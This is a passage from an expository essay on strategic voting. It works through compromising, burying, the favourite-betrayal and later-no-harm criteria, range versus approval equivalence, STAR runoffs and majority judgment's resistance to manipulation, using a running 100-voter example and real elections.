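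The proof relies on Arrow's theorem. If a method gave every voter a ballot that was best however others voted, we could use it to build a collective ranking. To compare A with B, we move both to the top of every voter's preferences, keeping each voter's order of the two, and rank higher whichever one the method elects. Gibbard showed that a ranking built this way meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship. By Arrow's theorem, the ranking must have a dictator, and that voter also dictates the result under the original method.

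Two methods remove the incentive to misreport. If preferences are single-peaked, officials can ask for each voter's favourite position on the line and elect the candidate at the median. A voter to the left of the median can only move it further right by misreporting, so nobody gains. Officials could instead draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but few people would want to choose a president this way. Among our 100 voters, A would have a 40 percent chance of winning, B 35 percent and C 25 percent.

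### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems show only that voters can sometimes gain by misreporting, not how often they could gain, how many would have to act together, or what they would need to know.

A single voter can change the result only when it is very close. In *CSC304 L15*, Shah gives an example with three voters and four candidates under the Borda count. Two voters rank them B, A, C, D and the third ranks them A, B, C, D, so B beats A by 8 points to 7. If the third voter moves B to the bottom, B falls to 6 and A wins. Changing the result in a large electorate usually takes a group, whose members need a fair idea of how everyone else will vote. Conitzer and Walsh consider full knowledge of the other ballots a strong assumption.

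Finding a false ballot that helps can also be difficult. For IRV and ranked pairs, no known procedure does it quickly in every case as the number of candidates grows. This offers little protection in practice, because a handful of candidates leaves few possible rankings to try, and Walsh found that a computer could often work out how to manipulate IRV even with hundreds of candidates.

### Compromising

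Voters compromise when they raise an acceptable candidate above their favourite to stop someone worse. Among our 100 voters, 35 rank B, C, A. Under plurality, IRV, minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze, their last choice, A, wins if everyone votes sincerely. They can elect C instead if enough of them move C to the top.

| Method | Voters needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IRV | 6 | B goes out with 29 first places, and C beats A 60 to 40 |
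| Plurality | 16 | C 41, A 40, B 19 |
| Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze | 16 | B's majority over C falls to 59, now the smallest in the cycle |

Under IRV, six switches leave B with 29 first places and C with 31, so B is eliminated and the other 29 ballots in the group transfer to C. The Condorcet methods in the table break the cycle by disregarding its smallest majority, which is initially C's 60 to 40 win over A. Each switch takes a vote from B's 75 to 25 win over C. After 16 switches, that win is 59 to 41 and has become the smallest majority, so these methods disregard it instead and elect C.

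The strategy is safe for this group. If too few voters switch, A still wins, and any number from the minimum up to all 35 elects C.

It would be a mistake to conclude from the table that IRV is generally easier to manipulate than minimax. One set of rankings says nothing about how often such opportunities arise, and this set contains a cycle, which is rare. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, proves that compromising never works under a Condorcet method when there is a sincere Condorcet winner. Suppose that winner is W, and some voters raise A to the top because they prefer A to W. They already ranked A above W, so A gains nothing in that contest, and W's contests with everyone else don't change either. W still beats every rival. (Green-Armytage also counts any higher ranking or rating for a candidate as compromising, even if it doesn't overtake the voter's favourite.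 On that definition, approval and range voting are vulnerable too.)

Voters under IRV or a two-round runoff may need to compromise even without a cycle. *Towards Less Manipulable Voting Systems* (Durand, 2015) discusses the 2002 French presidential election, where Chirac led the first round with 19.9 percent, ahead of Le Pen with 16.9 and Jospin with 16.2. Some polls suggested that Jospin would have beaten any opponent in the second round, but he missed qualifying by 0.7 points. People who preferred him to Chirac but voted for one of the 13 minor candidates could have got him into the second round by voting for him instead.

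Durand objects to methods that make strategic voting necessary, because sincere voters may later find that a false ballot would have served them better. He doesn't blame voters who act strategically. Conitzer and Walsh add that such methods favour the well informed. They also warn that if everyone abandons a candidate who seems certain to lose, nobody learns how much support that candidate had.

### Burying

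Burying a strong rival means ranking that candidate lower than you sincerely would. The Borda count makes this tempting because a candidate loses a point for each place they drop. When everyone votes sincerely in our Borda election, B wins with 110 points to A's 105. The 40 voters who sincerely rank A, B, C could make B lose by ranking A, C, B instead.

| Voters who bury B | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
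| 0 | 105 | 110 | 85 | B |
| 6 | 105 | 104 | 91 | A |
| 20 | 105 | 90 | 105 | A and C tie |
| 21 | 105 | 89 | 106 | C |
| 40 | 105 | 70 | 125 | C |

Six voters misreporting their rankings are enough to elect A. But each of them also gives C a point, and if more than 20 misreport, C wins, which is the worst result for the whole group. They would need good polling and a way to stop most of their own side from misreporting. Borda reportedly answered his critics that his scheme was "intended only for honest men".

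Voters can also gain by compromising under the Borda count. If 6 of C's 25 supporters move A to the top of their ballots, A rises to 111 points and beats B, whom they rank last.

The risk from burying depends partly on how officials score unranked candidates. *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (Lieberman and Jones, 2026) compares two ways of scoring short ballots. On the pessimistic count, an unranked candidate gets no points. A's supporters could then rank only A, which takes a point from B without giving one to C. Even if all 40 did so, A would win with 105 points to C's 85 and B's 70. On the optimistic count, every unranked candidate gets the points for the next place on the ballot, so A's supporters would have to bury B to lower B's score. Lieberman and Jones find the same pattern in the version of the Borda count that elects several candidates, where the pessimistic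 count encourages short ballots and the optimistic count encourages burying.

Burying can also succeed under Condorcet methods by creating a false cycle. In Green-Armytage's example, 49 percent of voters rank a right-of-centre candidate first, but a left-of-centre candidate is the Condorcet winner. If the 49 percent falsely rank a left-wing candidate second, the left-of-centre candidate loses to the left-wing one, and minimax elects the right-of-centre candidate.

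Our 100 ballots could have come about this way. Suppose the 35 voters who rank B, C, A really prefer A to C. Then A is the true Condorcet winner, and the cycle exists only because B's supporters have buried A. Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze still elect A, because C's false majority of 60 over A is smaller than A's majority of 65 over B. But Black's rule, which uses the Borda count when there is a cycle, elects B, so burying A succeeds. The choice of cycle-breaking rule therefore also determines whether voters gain by creating false cycles.

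Burying never works under plurality or IRV. If you rank A above B, moving B further down can't affect the count while A is still in the race, and it can't help A once A is out. In this version of the electorate, no other strategy works under IRV either, because A is the Condorcet winner and has 40 of the 100 first places. Green-Armytage proves that if the Condorcet winner is the first choice of more than a third of the voters, IRV elects that candidate and no group can profit by misreporting.

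IRV has its own weakness, which is that voters can sometimes gain by helping a weak opponent reach the final round. *Properties of Preferential Election Rules* (Woodall, 1994) gives an example in which twelve voters rank X first, six rank Y, Z, X, and seven rank Z, X, Y. Y is eliminated and Z beats X by 13 to 12. But if two of X's supporters rank their favourite last by voting Y, Z, X, then Z is eliminated first and X beats Y by 17 to 8. This is riskier than compromising because it depends on the exact order of elimination.

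### Protecting a favourite

Many voters want to know whether they will ever have to demote their favourite under a voting method, and whether supporting another candidate as well can hurt their favourite. Each question corresponds to a formal criterion.

*Geometric construction of voting methods that protect voters' first choices* (Small, 2010) defines the favourite betrayal criterion. A method meets it if voters never have to place another candidate above their favourite to get the best result they can. Plurality, IRV, minimax and ranked pairs fail because B's supporters in our electorate can elect C only by moving C above B. The Borda count fails because C's supporters must move A above C to get their best result.

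Approval and range voting meet this criterion. If you raise your favourite's score to the top on any ballot, no other candidate's total changes, so either the winner stays the same or your favourite wins. Small regards this as a weaker kind of protection, because you may still need to give an acceptable candidate the same top score. He also considers a stronger criterion that removes that need. One method that meets it gives a point to every candidate except the one ranked last, but under that method a first place is worth no more than a second.

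The other criterion, later-no-harm, requires that adding further choices at the bottom of a ballot never hurt anyone ranked above them (Woodall 1996, *Monotonicity and Single-Seat Election Rules*). IRV passes because officials don't look at a second choice until they have eliminated the first. The Borda count fails because a point for a voter's second choice can make the first choice lose.

Approval ballots have no later preferences, so Wikipedia's *Later-no-harm criterion* marks the criterion as not applicable to approval voting. But approving a second choice can still make a voter's favorite lose. If the 40 voters in our first group approve both A and B, B wins by 75 approvals to 65. If 11 of them approve only A, A wins by 65 to 64. Range voting fails the criterion for the same reason, which is one reason voters are tempted to exaggerate their scores.

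| Method | Might you need to demote your favourite? | Can supporting another candidate hurt your favourite? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Yes | No, because you can't support another |
| IRV | Yes | No |
| Borda count | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze | Yes | Yes |
| Approval and range voting | No | Yes |

None of these methods has a "no" in both columns. IRV doesn't count your second choice until your favourite is eliminated, so naming a second choice can't hurt your favourite. But your second choice may be eliminated first for lack of your support, so you may have to rank that candidate at the top. Approval and range voting count your support for both candidates at once, which helps your second choice in time but also counts against your favourite.

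A Condorcet method might seem to avoid the problem, because a ballot ranking A, B, C counts for A against B and for B against C at the same time. Woodall proves that no Condorcet method can satisfy later-no-harm. He starts with ballots like these:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 3 | A only |
| 2 | A, C, B |
| 3 | B only |
| 2 | B, A, C |
| 3 | C only |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The three candidates are in identical positions, so a fair method must declare a tie. Woodall assumes that some tiny change in the proportions would break the tie, and we can suppose that A then wins. If the three voters who listed only A now add B as their second choice, B beats A by 7 to 5 and C by 8 to 7. B is then the Condorcet winner and must be elected, so these voters have made A lose by adding a second choice.

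This doesn't prove that the two protections are incompatible in general, since a method that ignored the ballots would provide both. The criteria also don't measure how often a method violates them, because a single counterexample is enough to fail. Minimax fails both criteria, but voters can gain by compromising under minimax only if there is no Condorcet winner.

Supporters of IRV usually value later-no-harm highly because it lets them tell voters that ranking a second choice can't hurt their first. Dummett called the property "quite unreasonable". The objection is easiest to see in the 2022 special election for Alaska's US House seat, where Nick Begich was eliminated first and Mary Peltola then beat Sarah Palin. *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) accepts that Palin's supporters had no influence over the choice between Peltola and Begich. It defends this on the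 principle that second choices should count for supporters of minor candidates, but not for supporters of a major one. This view is consistent but offers little to a Palin supporter who wanted above all to stop Peltola. If enough Palin supporters had ranked Begich first, he would have faced Peltola in the final round instead.

Electowiki's *Later-no-harm criterion* notes that later-no-harm protects the candidates a voter has already ranked, not the voter's interests in general. Todd and Volić give an example in which their own method fails the criterion. A voter who has ranked C first and A second adds B third, and the winner changes from A to C. Adding B harms A, which violates the criterion, but it elects the voter's favourite.

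## Does range voting turn into approval voting when voters are strategic?

Range voters never need to score anyone above their favourite, but they have a reason to exaggerate. For example, one of the 40 voters who score A 5, B 4 and C 0 does best with a ballot of 5, 0, 0 if the close race is between A and B, and with 5, 5, 0 if it is between B and C. Either way, the best ballot uses only the highest and lowest scores, like an approval ballot. A voter who is unsure which race will be close has to weigh several possibilities.

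### What one more point is worth

Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, modelled this decision. A ballot affects the outcome only if it changes the winner, so the voter considers every pair of candidates who might tie for first place. The expected gain from a ballot is the sum, over all pairs i and j, of

pᵢⱼ × (sᵢ − sⱼ) × (uᵢ − uⱼ),

where pᵢⱼ is the chance that the two tie for first, the s's are the voter's scores and the u's are the utilities of each candidate's victory to the voter. The score difference matters because a ballot that puts five points between two candidates can overturn a deficit of up to five points. In a large electorate, each of these small deficits is about equally likely.

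For the voter with utilities of 5, 4 and 0, each point given to B is worth

4 × (chance of a B–C tie) − 1 × (chance of an A–B tie).

Each point for B makes B more likely to beat C, which would gain this voter four units, but also more likely to beat A, which would lose the voter one. The voter should therefore give B a 5 if B–C ties are more than a quarter as likely as A–B ties, and a 0 if they are less likely than that. Each point has the same expected value, so a middle score is never better than both 0 and 5. All scores are equally good when that value is zero.

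The best extreme ballot never reverses the voter's order of preference when there are three candidates, but it can when there are four. Suppose a voter prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to S, and the close race will almost certainly be either P against Q or R against S. The best ballot gives the top score to P and R and the bottom score to Q and S, which places R above Q although the voter prefers Q. Smith (2009) accepts in *Range voting optimal strategy theorem* that an extreme ballot is always among the best in this model but may not be honest.

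### The equivalence theorem

Myerson and Weber call an election result a voting equilibrium if it confirms the beliefs about close races that voters used to decide how to vote. They also assume voters believe that strong candidates are much more likely than weak ones to tie for first.

In *Preference Intensity Representation* (2014), Núñez and Laslier used this model to compare methods that add up points. They proved that range voting, on any finite scale, is strategically equivalent to approval voting in large elections. Every equilibrium under one method has a counterpart under the other with the same likely winners and beliefs about ties.

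The proof replaces middle scores with a mixture of extreme ones. Suppose in some equilibrium all 40 of A's supporters give A 5 points, B 4 and the third candidate 0. If 32 of them switch to 5, 5, 0 and the other eight to 5, 0, 0, the group still gives A 200 points and B 160, so the totals stay the same and nobody else has a reason to change.

The 40 voters don't lose by switching either. Because the expected gain is linear in the scores, the gain from 5, 4, 0 is four-fifths of the gain from 5, 5, 0 plus one-fifth of the gain from 5, 0, 0. If one of the extreme ballots were better than the other, it would also be better than 5, 4, 0, and strategic voters wouldn't have chosen 5, 4, 0. So all three ballots are equally good. Replacing every middle score this way and dividing all scores by five gives an approval election.

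The theorem shows that middle scores add no new outcomes if all voters are strategic and agree about which ties are likely. It doesn't imply that everyone will exaggerate. The same reasoning applies to cumulative voting, where voters divide a fixed number of points among the candidates. Its extreme ballots put every point on one candidate, so it is equivalent to plurality under the same assumptions.

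### When a middle score is best

The formula assumes that one voter's ballot doesn't affect how likely each tie is, and that three-way ties are too rare to matter. Neither assumption is safe in a committee. Núñez and Laslier give an example with seven voters and scores from 0 to 2. One voter values a win for X at 0, for Y at 6 and for Z at 1. The other six have given X a total of 6 points and Z a total of 5, and Y's total from them is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4. The first voter gives Y the maximum of 2 and has to choose a score for Z. A lottery breaks any tie.

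| Score for Z | If Y has 2 or 3 | If Y has 4 | Average value to the voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | X wins | X and Y tie | 1.00 |
| 1 | X and Z tie | All three tie | 1.11 |
| 2 | Z wins | Z wins | 1.00 |

The middle score is the only best reply. It gives Z a chance of stopping X without ruling out a win for Y.

A strategic voter's best score for a candidate can fall between the two extremes and still differ from the honest score. In *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems*, Smith (2005) simulated a three-voter election on a scale from 0 to 1, in which one voter knew one of the other ballots and nothing about the last. That voter's honest score for the middle candidate was 0.83. Giving about 0.58 produced a better average result than the honest score, which in turn did better than either 0 or 1. In *Overstating*, an earlier working paper, Núñez writes that a longer scale makes little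 difference to who can win a small election, even though voters no longer need to exaggerate.

### Where should a voter draw the line?

A strategic range voter in a large election must decide which candidates to give the top score, just as an approval voter must decide which to approve. A voter who knows nothing about how others will vote treats all ties as equally likely. The value of a point for a candidate is then the sum of the differences between the voter's utility for that candidate and for each rival. This sum is positive exactly when the voter's utility for the candidate is above their average utility across all the candidates, which explains Weber's rule of approving every candidate who is better than average.

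Voters who have some idea of each candidate's chances can use a more general rule, which Smith traces to work by Hoffman, Merrill, and Brams and Fishburn in the late 1970s and early 1980s. If the chance of a tie between two candidates is proportional to the product of their chances of winning, a voter should approve every candidate who would be better than the expected result, which is the average utility weighted by each candidate's chance of winning. Suppose our voter with utilities of 5, 4 and 0 gives A and B a 45 percent chance each and C 10 percent. The expected result is worth 4.05, so the voter should approve only A. If C's chance rises to 20 percent and A and B have 40 percent each, the expected result falls to 3.6, and the voter should approve B too.

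Reliable polls make the decision simpler. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, proved that a voter who expects a particular winner and a particular runner-up should follow what we can call the leader rule:

- Approve every candidate you prefer to the expected winner.
- Approve the expected winner only if you prefer that candidate to the main challenger.

Laslier assumes that each vote has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded, so the totals vary slightly from what voters intended. Suppose polls put L first, M second and X third. Approving X can matter only if X is in a near-tie for first place with L or M. A tie with M for first also requires L to fall behind both, which takes a far less likely pattern of errors. As the electorate grows, the chance of an X–M tie becomes negligible compared with the chance of an X–L tie. A voter should therefore approve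 X if they prefer X to L, even if the choice between X and M matters much more to them. L's most likely tie is with M, so the voter should approve L if they prefer L to M.

Under this rule, the best ballot no longer depends on how strongly the voter prefers one candidate to another, only on the order of preference. The best ballot is also sincere. It can't approve one candidate and leave out another the voter likes more, as the ballot for P and R did, because the voter compares everyone else with the same leader.

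A tie is unlikely, but Laslier points out that people already expect others to consider one when they criticise voters for minor candidates. After George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in the 2000 American presidential election, many said that the state's 97,421 Ralph Nader voters had been irrational to ignore a possible near-tie between Bush and Al Gore.

Suppose our 100 voters expect B to finish first and A second, as under sincere range voting. Under the leader rule, the 40 approve only A, the 35 approve only B, and the 25 approve C and A. A wins with 65 approvals to B's 35 and C's 25. If range voters use the same rule with scores of 5 and 0, every total is five times as large and A still wins. If a poll showed this result, voters would see A as the new leader and might have reason to change their ballots again.

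### Does approval voting beg for strategy?

In *The Problem of Strategic Behavior under Approval Voting*, Niemi (1984) accepted that approval voting works remarkably well if each voter sorts the candidates into two groups and is indifferent within each. Such voters have a simple ballot that is both honest and strategically best. But he called this assumption contrived. Voters with more than two levels of preference have several sincere ballots, and Niemi thought that having to choose among them "almost begs the voter to think and behave strategically".

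Brams and Fishburn published a reply in 1985. Since their 1978 article, they had defended approval voting on the grounds that voters seldom need to cast an insincere ballot. They had also shown that voters should always approve their favourite and never their last choice, so with three candidates only sincere ballots remain. In *Behavioral Heterogeneity Under Approval and Plurality Voting*, Lehtinen contrasts this with Niemi's view that even a sincere ballot may require a good deal of strategic thought.

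Both claims can be true. Approval voters rarely have a reason to state a false preference, which is an advantage over plurality and the Borda count. But a voter with utilities of 5, 4 and 0 for A, B and C can be honest whether or not she approves B. The leader rule addresses much of Niemi's worry about effort, since voters need to know only who is first and second. It is less useful in a primary or a local election with no good polls. A voter who approves both A and B has no influence if the race is between those two.

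### Benham's example

Voters who can't tell who is ahead may produce a bad result even if each follows the best available rule. Smith discusses an example that uses scores from 0 to 9 and is based on one by Chris Benham, a critic of range voting.

| Voters | A | B | C | Voter's average | Approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 4.33 | A |
| 36 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 4.67 | B and C |
| 19 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 4.33 | C |

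When voters score sincerely, B wins with 580 points to A's 405 and C's 351. B is also the Condorcet winner, beating A by 55 to 45 and C by 81 to 19. But if all voters approve the candidates they score above their own average, the order reverses, with C getting 55 approvals, A 45 and B 36.

B does badly because 64 voters score B just a third of a point below their average, and an extreme ballot therefore gives B the lowest possible score. If the 45 had given B a 5 instead of a 4, B would have been above their average and won with 81 approvals.

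A poll showing C and A in the lead doesn't necessarily help, because voters who set their approval cutoff halfway between their utilities for those two cast the same ballots as before. The leader rule corrects the result. The 45 prefer B to C, the expected winner, so they approve B as well as A, and B wins with 81 approvals to C's 55 and A's 45. Smith uses this argument to defend range voting, and it works in this example. Benham's objection still applies to elections where voters know little about each other's intentions, and he thinks a good method should handle those too.

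Smith also argues that such cases are rare or do little damage. He used simulations to measure Bayesian regret, the average utility that society loses by not electing the candidate with the highest total utility. To make the test hard for approval voting, he compared approval voters who all used the average rule with Condorcet voters who were all honest. Approval voting usually did better with three candidates, and the Condorcet method usually did with five. The larger regret was usually no more than 1.4 times the smaller.

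Smith concedes that a Condorcet method would be better if voters behaved this way and elections always had at least five candidates. But he expects many Condorcet voters to misreport their preferences and many range voters to be honest or better informed. The simulations can't test that expectation, because he chose how the voters would behave.

### When only some voters exaggerate

The equivalence theorem assumes that everyone is strategic. Range voting has a different problem when some voters exaggerate and others don't.

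Among our 100 voters, A overtakes B once 22 of A's 40 supporters lower B's score from 4 to 0. Unlike burying B under the Borda count, this adds nothing to C's score, so all 40 can safely do it if everyone else stays sincere. B's 35 supporters can't respond by widening the gap between B and A, since they already give B a 5 and A a 0.

Some people would welcome this result, because 65 of the 100 voters prefer A to B. But uneven exaggeration can also defeat a majority, as it did in the earlier electorate where 60 voters sincerely score A at 5 and B at 3 and 40 do the reverse. A has an honest lead of 40 points. Each voter who lowers the rival to 0 moves the lead by three points, so

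A's lead = 40 + 3 × (exaggerators for A − exaggerators for B).

B wins if B's supporters include at least 14 more exaggerators than A's do, for example 20 against 6. If the same proportion of each camp exaggerates, A's lead grows, because A's camp is larger. The danger is therefore greatest when one side is better organised, follows the polls more closely or is more willing to exaggerate. Honest voters then lose influence to people whose preferences may be no stronger than theirs.

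Approval voting removes the middle scores, but honest voters can still lose influence. If the 60 approve everyone they would honestly score at 3 or more, they approve both candidates. If the 40 approve only B, B wins by 100 to 60. The 60 gave up their influence over the result by setting their threshold for approval too low to separate the candidates. Still, an approval ballot makes the choice explicit, while a range voter may not realise that an honest 3 carries less weight than a 0 or a 5. Advocates of range voting could advise everyone to use only the highest and lowest scores, but then the scores in between would serve little purpose.

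### What STAR's runoff changes

STAR's runoff counts each ballot as one full vote, so unequal exaggeration between the two finalists doesn't affect who wins it. In the example with 60 and 40 voters, A and B both reach the runoff and A wins by 60 to 40, however low either side scores the other's candidate.

The runoff also gives voters a reason to keep their scores distinct. Ogren (2023), in *Candidate Incentive Distributions*, models a strategic STAR voter as choosing the scores that maximise

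0.1 × Σⱼ sⱼfⱼ + Σⱼ Σₖ sign(sⱼ − sₖ) × rⱼₖ.

The first sum covers the race to reach the runoff, where fⱼ is the voter's estimated gain from each point given to candidate j. This sum is linear and rewards exaggeration, as range voting does. The second sum covers the runoff. The sign is 1 if the voter scores j above k, −1 if below and 0 if the scores are equal, while rⱼₖ is the estimated chance that the two meet multiplied by the difference in their utilities. The higher-scored candidate gets the voter's full vote in the runoff whether the gap is one point or five, so the argument that an extreme ballot is always among the best no longer applies.

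We can see both effects by applying STAR's count to Benham's example, keeping the 0 to 9 scale. Suppose the 45, the 19 or both groups lower B's score from 4 to 0.

| Who lowers B to 0 | B | A | C | Range voting | STAR runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 580 | 405 | 351 | B wins | B beats A, 55 to 45 |
| The 45 | 400 | 405 | 351 | A wins | B beats A, 55 to 45 |
| The 19 | 504 | 405 | 351 | B wins | A beats B, 45 to 36 |
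| Both groups | 324 | 405 | 351 | A wins | C beats A, 55 to 45 |

The 45 voters who favour A can win by exaggerating their scores under range voting, but not under STAR. Under STAR, the 19 who favour C hurt themselves if only they exaggerate. They give both A and B a 0, which forfeits their votes in the runoff and helps elect A, whom they like least. B would have won if they had given B a 1.

When both groups lower B to 0, B misses the runoff and C wins, which is the worst result for the 45. If both groups lowered B only to 1, B would have 388 points, stay ahead of C and beat A in the runoff. Exaggeration can therefore still eliminate a widely acceptable candidate under STAR, but this is less likely when voters leave a one-point gap by giving that candidate 1 instead of 0.

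Alaska's 2022 special election, in which IRV eliminated Begich first and elected Peltola, suggests how much a single point can affect the result. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023) estimates the result under STAR from the ranked ballots. Even if every voter had given their second choice only one star, Peltola would have had the highest score but Begich would have beaten her in the runoff. The estimate assumes that voters who ranked all three candidates would have given their second choice at least one star.

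Wolk and colleagues used simulations to estimate how much a voter whose ballot tips the result can expect to gain from strategy. A gain of 100 percent would mean that strategy always replaced an average candidate with the voter's favourite. The best strategy they tested gained about 2 percent under STAR and 10 percent under approval voting. The successful STAR voters exaggerated their scores upward but kept the candidates in their true order of preference. None of the strategies tested was designed to put a weak opponent in the runoff. Wolk heads an organisation that campaigns for STAR.

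That omission matters in our 100-voter example. With sincere ballots, A beats B in the STAR runoff by 65 to 35. Suppose 29 of B's 35 supporters raise C's score from 1 to 5. C now has 276 points and A has 275, so B faces C instead of A. The 29 score both finalists equally, so their ballots count for neither in the runoff, but B still wins by 46 to 25. They have elected their favourite by giving B a weaker opponent. Under range voting they would have had no reason to try this, since B wins with sincere scores.

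Merrill and Nagel (1987), in *The effect of approval balloting on strategic voting under alternative decision rules*, found a related problem when they combined approval ballots with several stages of voting. Some features of these procedures encouraged voters to depart from purely sincere strategies, and occasionally to cast plainly insincere ballots. But choosing a weak opponent takes accurate polling and coordination, and Ogren cites studies of two-round elections in which few voters tried it. He found almost no research on how people vote strategically under STAR, apart from laboratory experiments.

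## How well does majority judgment resist misreporting?

Under range voting, voters gain by exaggerating because every point they add or remove changes a candidate's total. Under majority judgment, an exaggerated grade often changes nothing because the result depends on each candidate's median grade. How much this protects against misreporting depends on whether voters want each candidate to receive an accurate grade or want a particular candidate to win.

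### Grading one candidate

Suppose our 100 voters are grading only B, and each wants the final grade to be as close as possible to the one they think B deserves. Thirty-five think B deserves a 5, 40 a 4 and 25 a 1, so the majority-grade is 4. The 35 would like a higher result, but their grades are already above 4, and lowering them could only push the result down. The 25 would like a lower result, but a 0 counts as below 4 just as a 1 does. The 40 already have the result they want. So no voter can gain by misreporting, even as part of a group.

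Using an average would give many of them a reason to misreport. B's average is 3.6. The 40 could raise it to 4 by all giving B a 5, and the 25 could lower it to 3.35 by all giving B a 0.

The general result follows from a theorem by the economist Hervé Moulin, which Balinski and Laraki apply to grades. The theorem assumes that voters like the final grade less the further it is above or below their own. Voters then do best by grading honestly under any rule that sorts the grades and picks a fixed place, such as the median, the lowest or the tenth highest. To choose among these rules, Balinski and Laraki imagine someone who wants to bribe a judge to raise or lower a grade. If the lowest grade decides, any judge can lower the result. In the worst case, every judge is useful to the briber under that rule or an average, but only about half are useful under the median.

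A voter in our first group who cares which candidate wins may think B deserves a 4 and still want B's majority-grade to fall, because that would elect A. Balinski and Laraki prove that no grading method meeting their conditions can remove this incentive. If one did, A and B would stay in the same order when every voter gave the candidate they preferred the top grade and the other the bottom grade. The candidate with more supporters would then have the better grades and have to win, so the method would always follow the majority between two candidates and could produce cycles.

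### Raising one candidate or lowering the other

Majority judgment does have a weaker property, which Balinski and Laraki call partial strategy-proofness. Suppose B finishes ahead of A, and a voter who prefers A has graded A higher than B. The voter may be able to help by raising A's grade or by lowering B's, but never by both. The proof needs only the order of the grades:

1. Because B is ahead, B's majority-grade is at least as high as A's.
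2. Raising A's grade can help only if the voter gave A no more than A's majority-grade. In that case the voter's grade for B, which is lower still, is below B's majority-grade, so lowering it further changes nothing.
3. Lowering B's grade can help only if the voter gave B at least B's majority-grade. In that case the voter's grade for A, which is higher still, is above A's majority-grade, so raising it further changes nothing.

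This argument also holds for the tie-break, which counts only how many grades are above or below the majority-grade. A voter who already grades A above A's majority-grade and B below B's can neither raise A nor lower B any further. Under range voting, a voter who hasn't used the extreme scores can raise one candidate and lower the other at the same time.

Our electorate has one group of each kind. B wins with a majority-grade of 4 to A's 3, but 65 voters prefer A to B.

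| Group | Grade for A | Grade for B | What can help A | Voters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 who favour A | 5 | 4 | Lowering B | 25 |
| 25 who favour C | 3 | 1 | Raising A | 11 |

If 25 of A's supporters lower B to 0, only 50 voters still give B a 4 or more. That is no longer a majority, so B's majority-grade falls to 1 and A wins. If 11 of C's supporters raise A to 5, then 51 voters give A a 5, and A wins with a majority-grade of 5. C's supporters don't get their favourite, but they prefer A to B. Both strategies are safe, since A still wins if everyone in the group using the strategy does the same.

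Under range voting, 22 of A's supporters are enough to change the result, slightly fewer than the 25 needed under majority judgment. But C's 25 supporters can't change the range-voting result. Each can add two points to A and take one from B, so together they can close the gap by 75 points, and B leads by 85. Majority judgment is therefore a little harder for A's supporters to manipulate and much easier for C's. The theorem limits how each voter can influence the result, but it doesn't guarantee that manipulation takes more people. A median can also jump by more than one grade. When the eleventh of C's supporters misreports, A's majority-grade rises from 3 to 5, because nobody honestly gave A a 4.

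Partial strategy-proofness is also a modest property because other methods satisfy it too. Balinski and Laraki prove that ranking candidates by any fixed place in their sorted grades satisfies it. Even ranking candidates by their worst grade would satisfy it, although one hostile voter could then ruin any candidate's chances.

### How much difference it makes on real ballots

The property is most useful when the voters with the strongest preferences can't affect the result. This was nearly the case in the French poll of 2012, where Hollande's majority-grade was Good and Sarkozy's was Fair. On the ballots that Balinski and Laraki published, 40 percent of voters graded Sarkozy higher than Hollande, and about three-quarters of those gave Sarkozy Good or better and Hollande Fair or worse. These voters could not have changed either candidate's standing by exaggerating.

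They could have changed the result under range voting. If the seven grades are worth 0 to 6 points, Hollande averages 3.00 and Sarkozy 2.48. If the same three-quarters give Sarkozy a 6 and Hollande a 0, Sarkozy's average rises to 2.90, Hollande's falls to 2.68, and Sarkozy wins the election.

The remaining quarter still matter under majority judgment. If everyone who preferred Sarkozy exaggerated fully while everyone else stayed honest, Hollande would fall to Fair and Sarkozy would rise to Good, putting Sarkozy ahead of Hollande but behind Bayrou. If the voters who put Sarkozy only one grade above Hollande also stayed honest, Hollande would stay ahead of Sarkozy, but Bayrou would still win. Majority judgment therefore protects Hollande's lead over Sarkozy better than range voting does, but this depends on voters with mild preferences staying honest.

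Balinski and Laraki found a larger contrast in the men's figure skating short programme at the 2001 Four Continents Championships, where they considered the six leading skaters and nine judges. If the scores were averaged, any judge acting alone could have produced exactly the order they preferred. Under majority judgment, no judge could have usefully changed first or second place. Two judges could have achieved nothing, and four could only have swapped two neighbouring skaters, but one could have lifted a skater from sixth place to third.

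The comparison probably overstates majority judgment's advantage in elections. The judges' marks for these skaters were all between 9.8 and 11.7 on a scale from 0 to 12, so each judge could have greatly lowered a skater's average by giving a very low mark. Voters who already use most of the scale have less room to exaggerate.

### A full guarantee for polarised pairs

Under majority judgment, voters can't change the result between two polarised candidates by exaggerating their grades. Two candidates are polarised if no voter grades both higher than another voter does, and majority judgment ranks such a pair as the majority does. If some of A's supporters raise A to the top grade and lower B to the bottom grade, the pair stays polarised and the same voters prefer A, so the result stays the same.

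Balinski and Laraki prove that, among the methods meeting their conditions, only majority judgment gives this guarantee on every polarised pair. They consider the guarantee important because voters have the strongest motive to exaggerate when they love one candidate and hate the other.

The guarantee doesn't cover A and B in our electorate, because the first group grades both candidates higher (5 and 4) than the third group does (3 and 1). It wouldn't fully cover Hollande and Sarkozy either, since some voters liked both and others liked neither. The theorem also requires enough grades for voters to express every preference. It doesn't measure how often manipulation would succeed on other pairs, which researchers have tried to estimate by resampling real ballots.

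### Exaggerating without any information

Balinski and Laraki quote the political scientist Jack Nagel as arguing that majority judgment, unlike ranked methods, gives people a reason to vote strategically even when they know nothing about how others will vote. He expected voters to exaggerate for psychological reasons, simply because the ballot offers several grades.

Voters also have a rational reason to exaggerate. Between two candidates, giving the preferred one the top grade and the other the bottom grade can never hurt. Partial strategy-proofness means that at least half of this exaggeration will have no effect, but voters don't know which half, and useless exaggeration does them no harm. If everyone used only the top and bottom grades, the candidate with the most top grades would win, as under approval voting. With three or more candidates, voters would then face the familiar problem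 of deciding which candidates should get the top grade.

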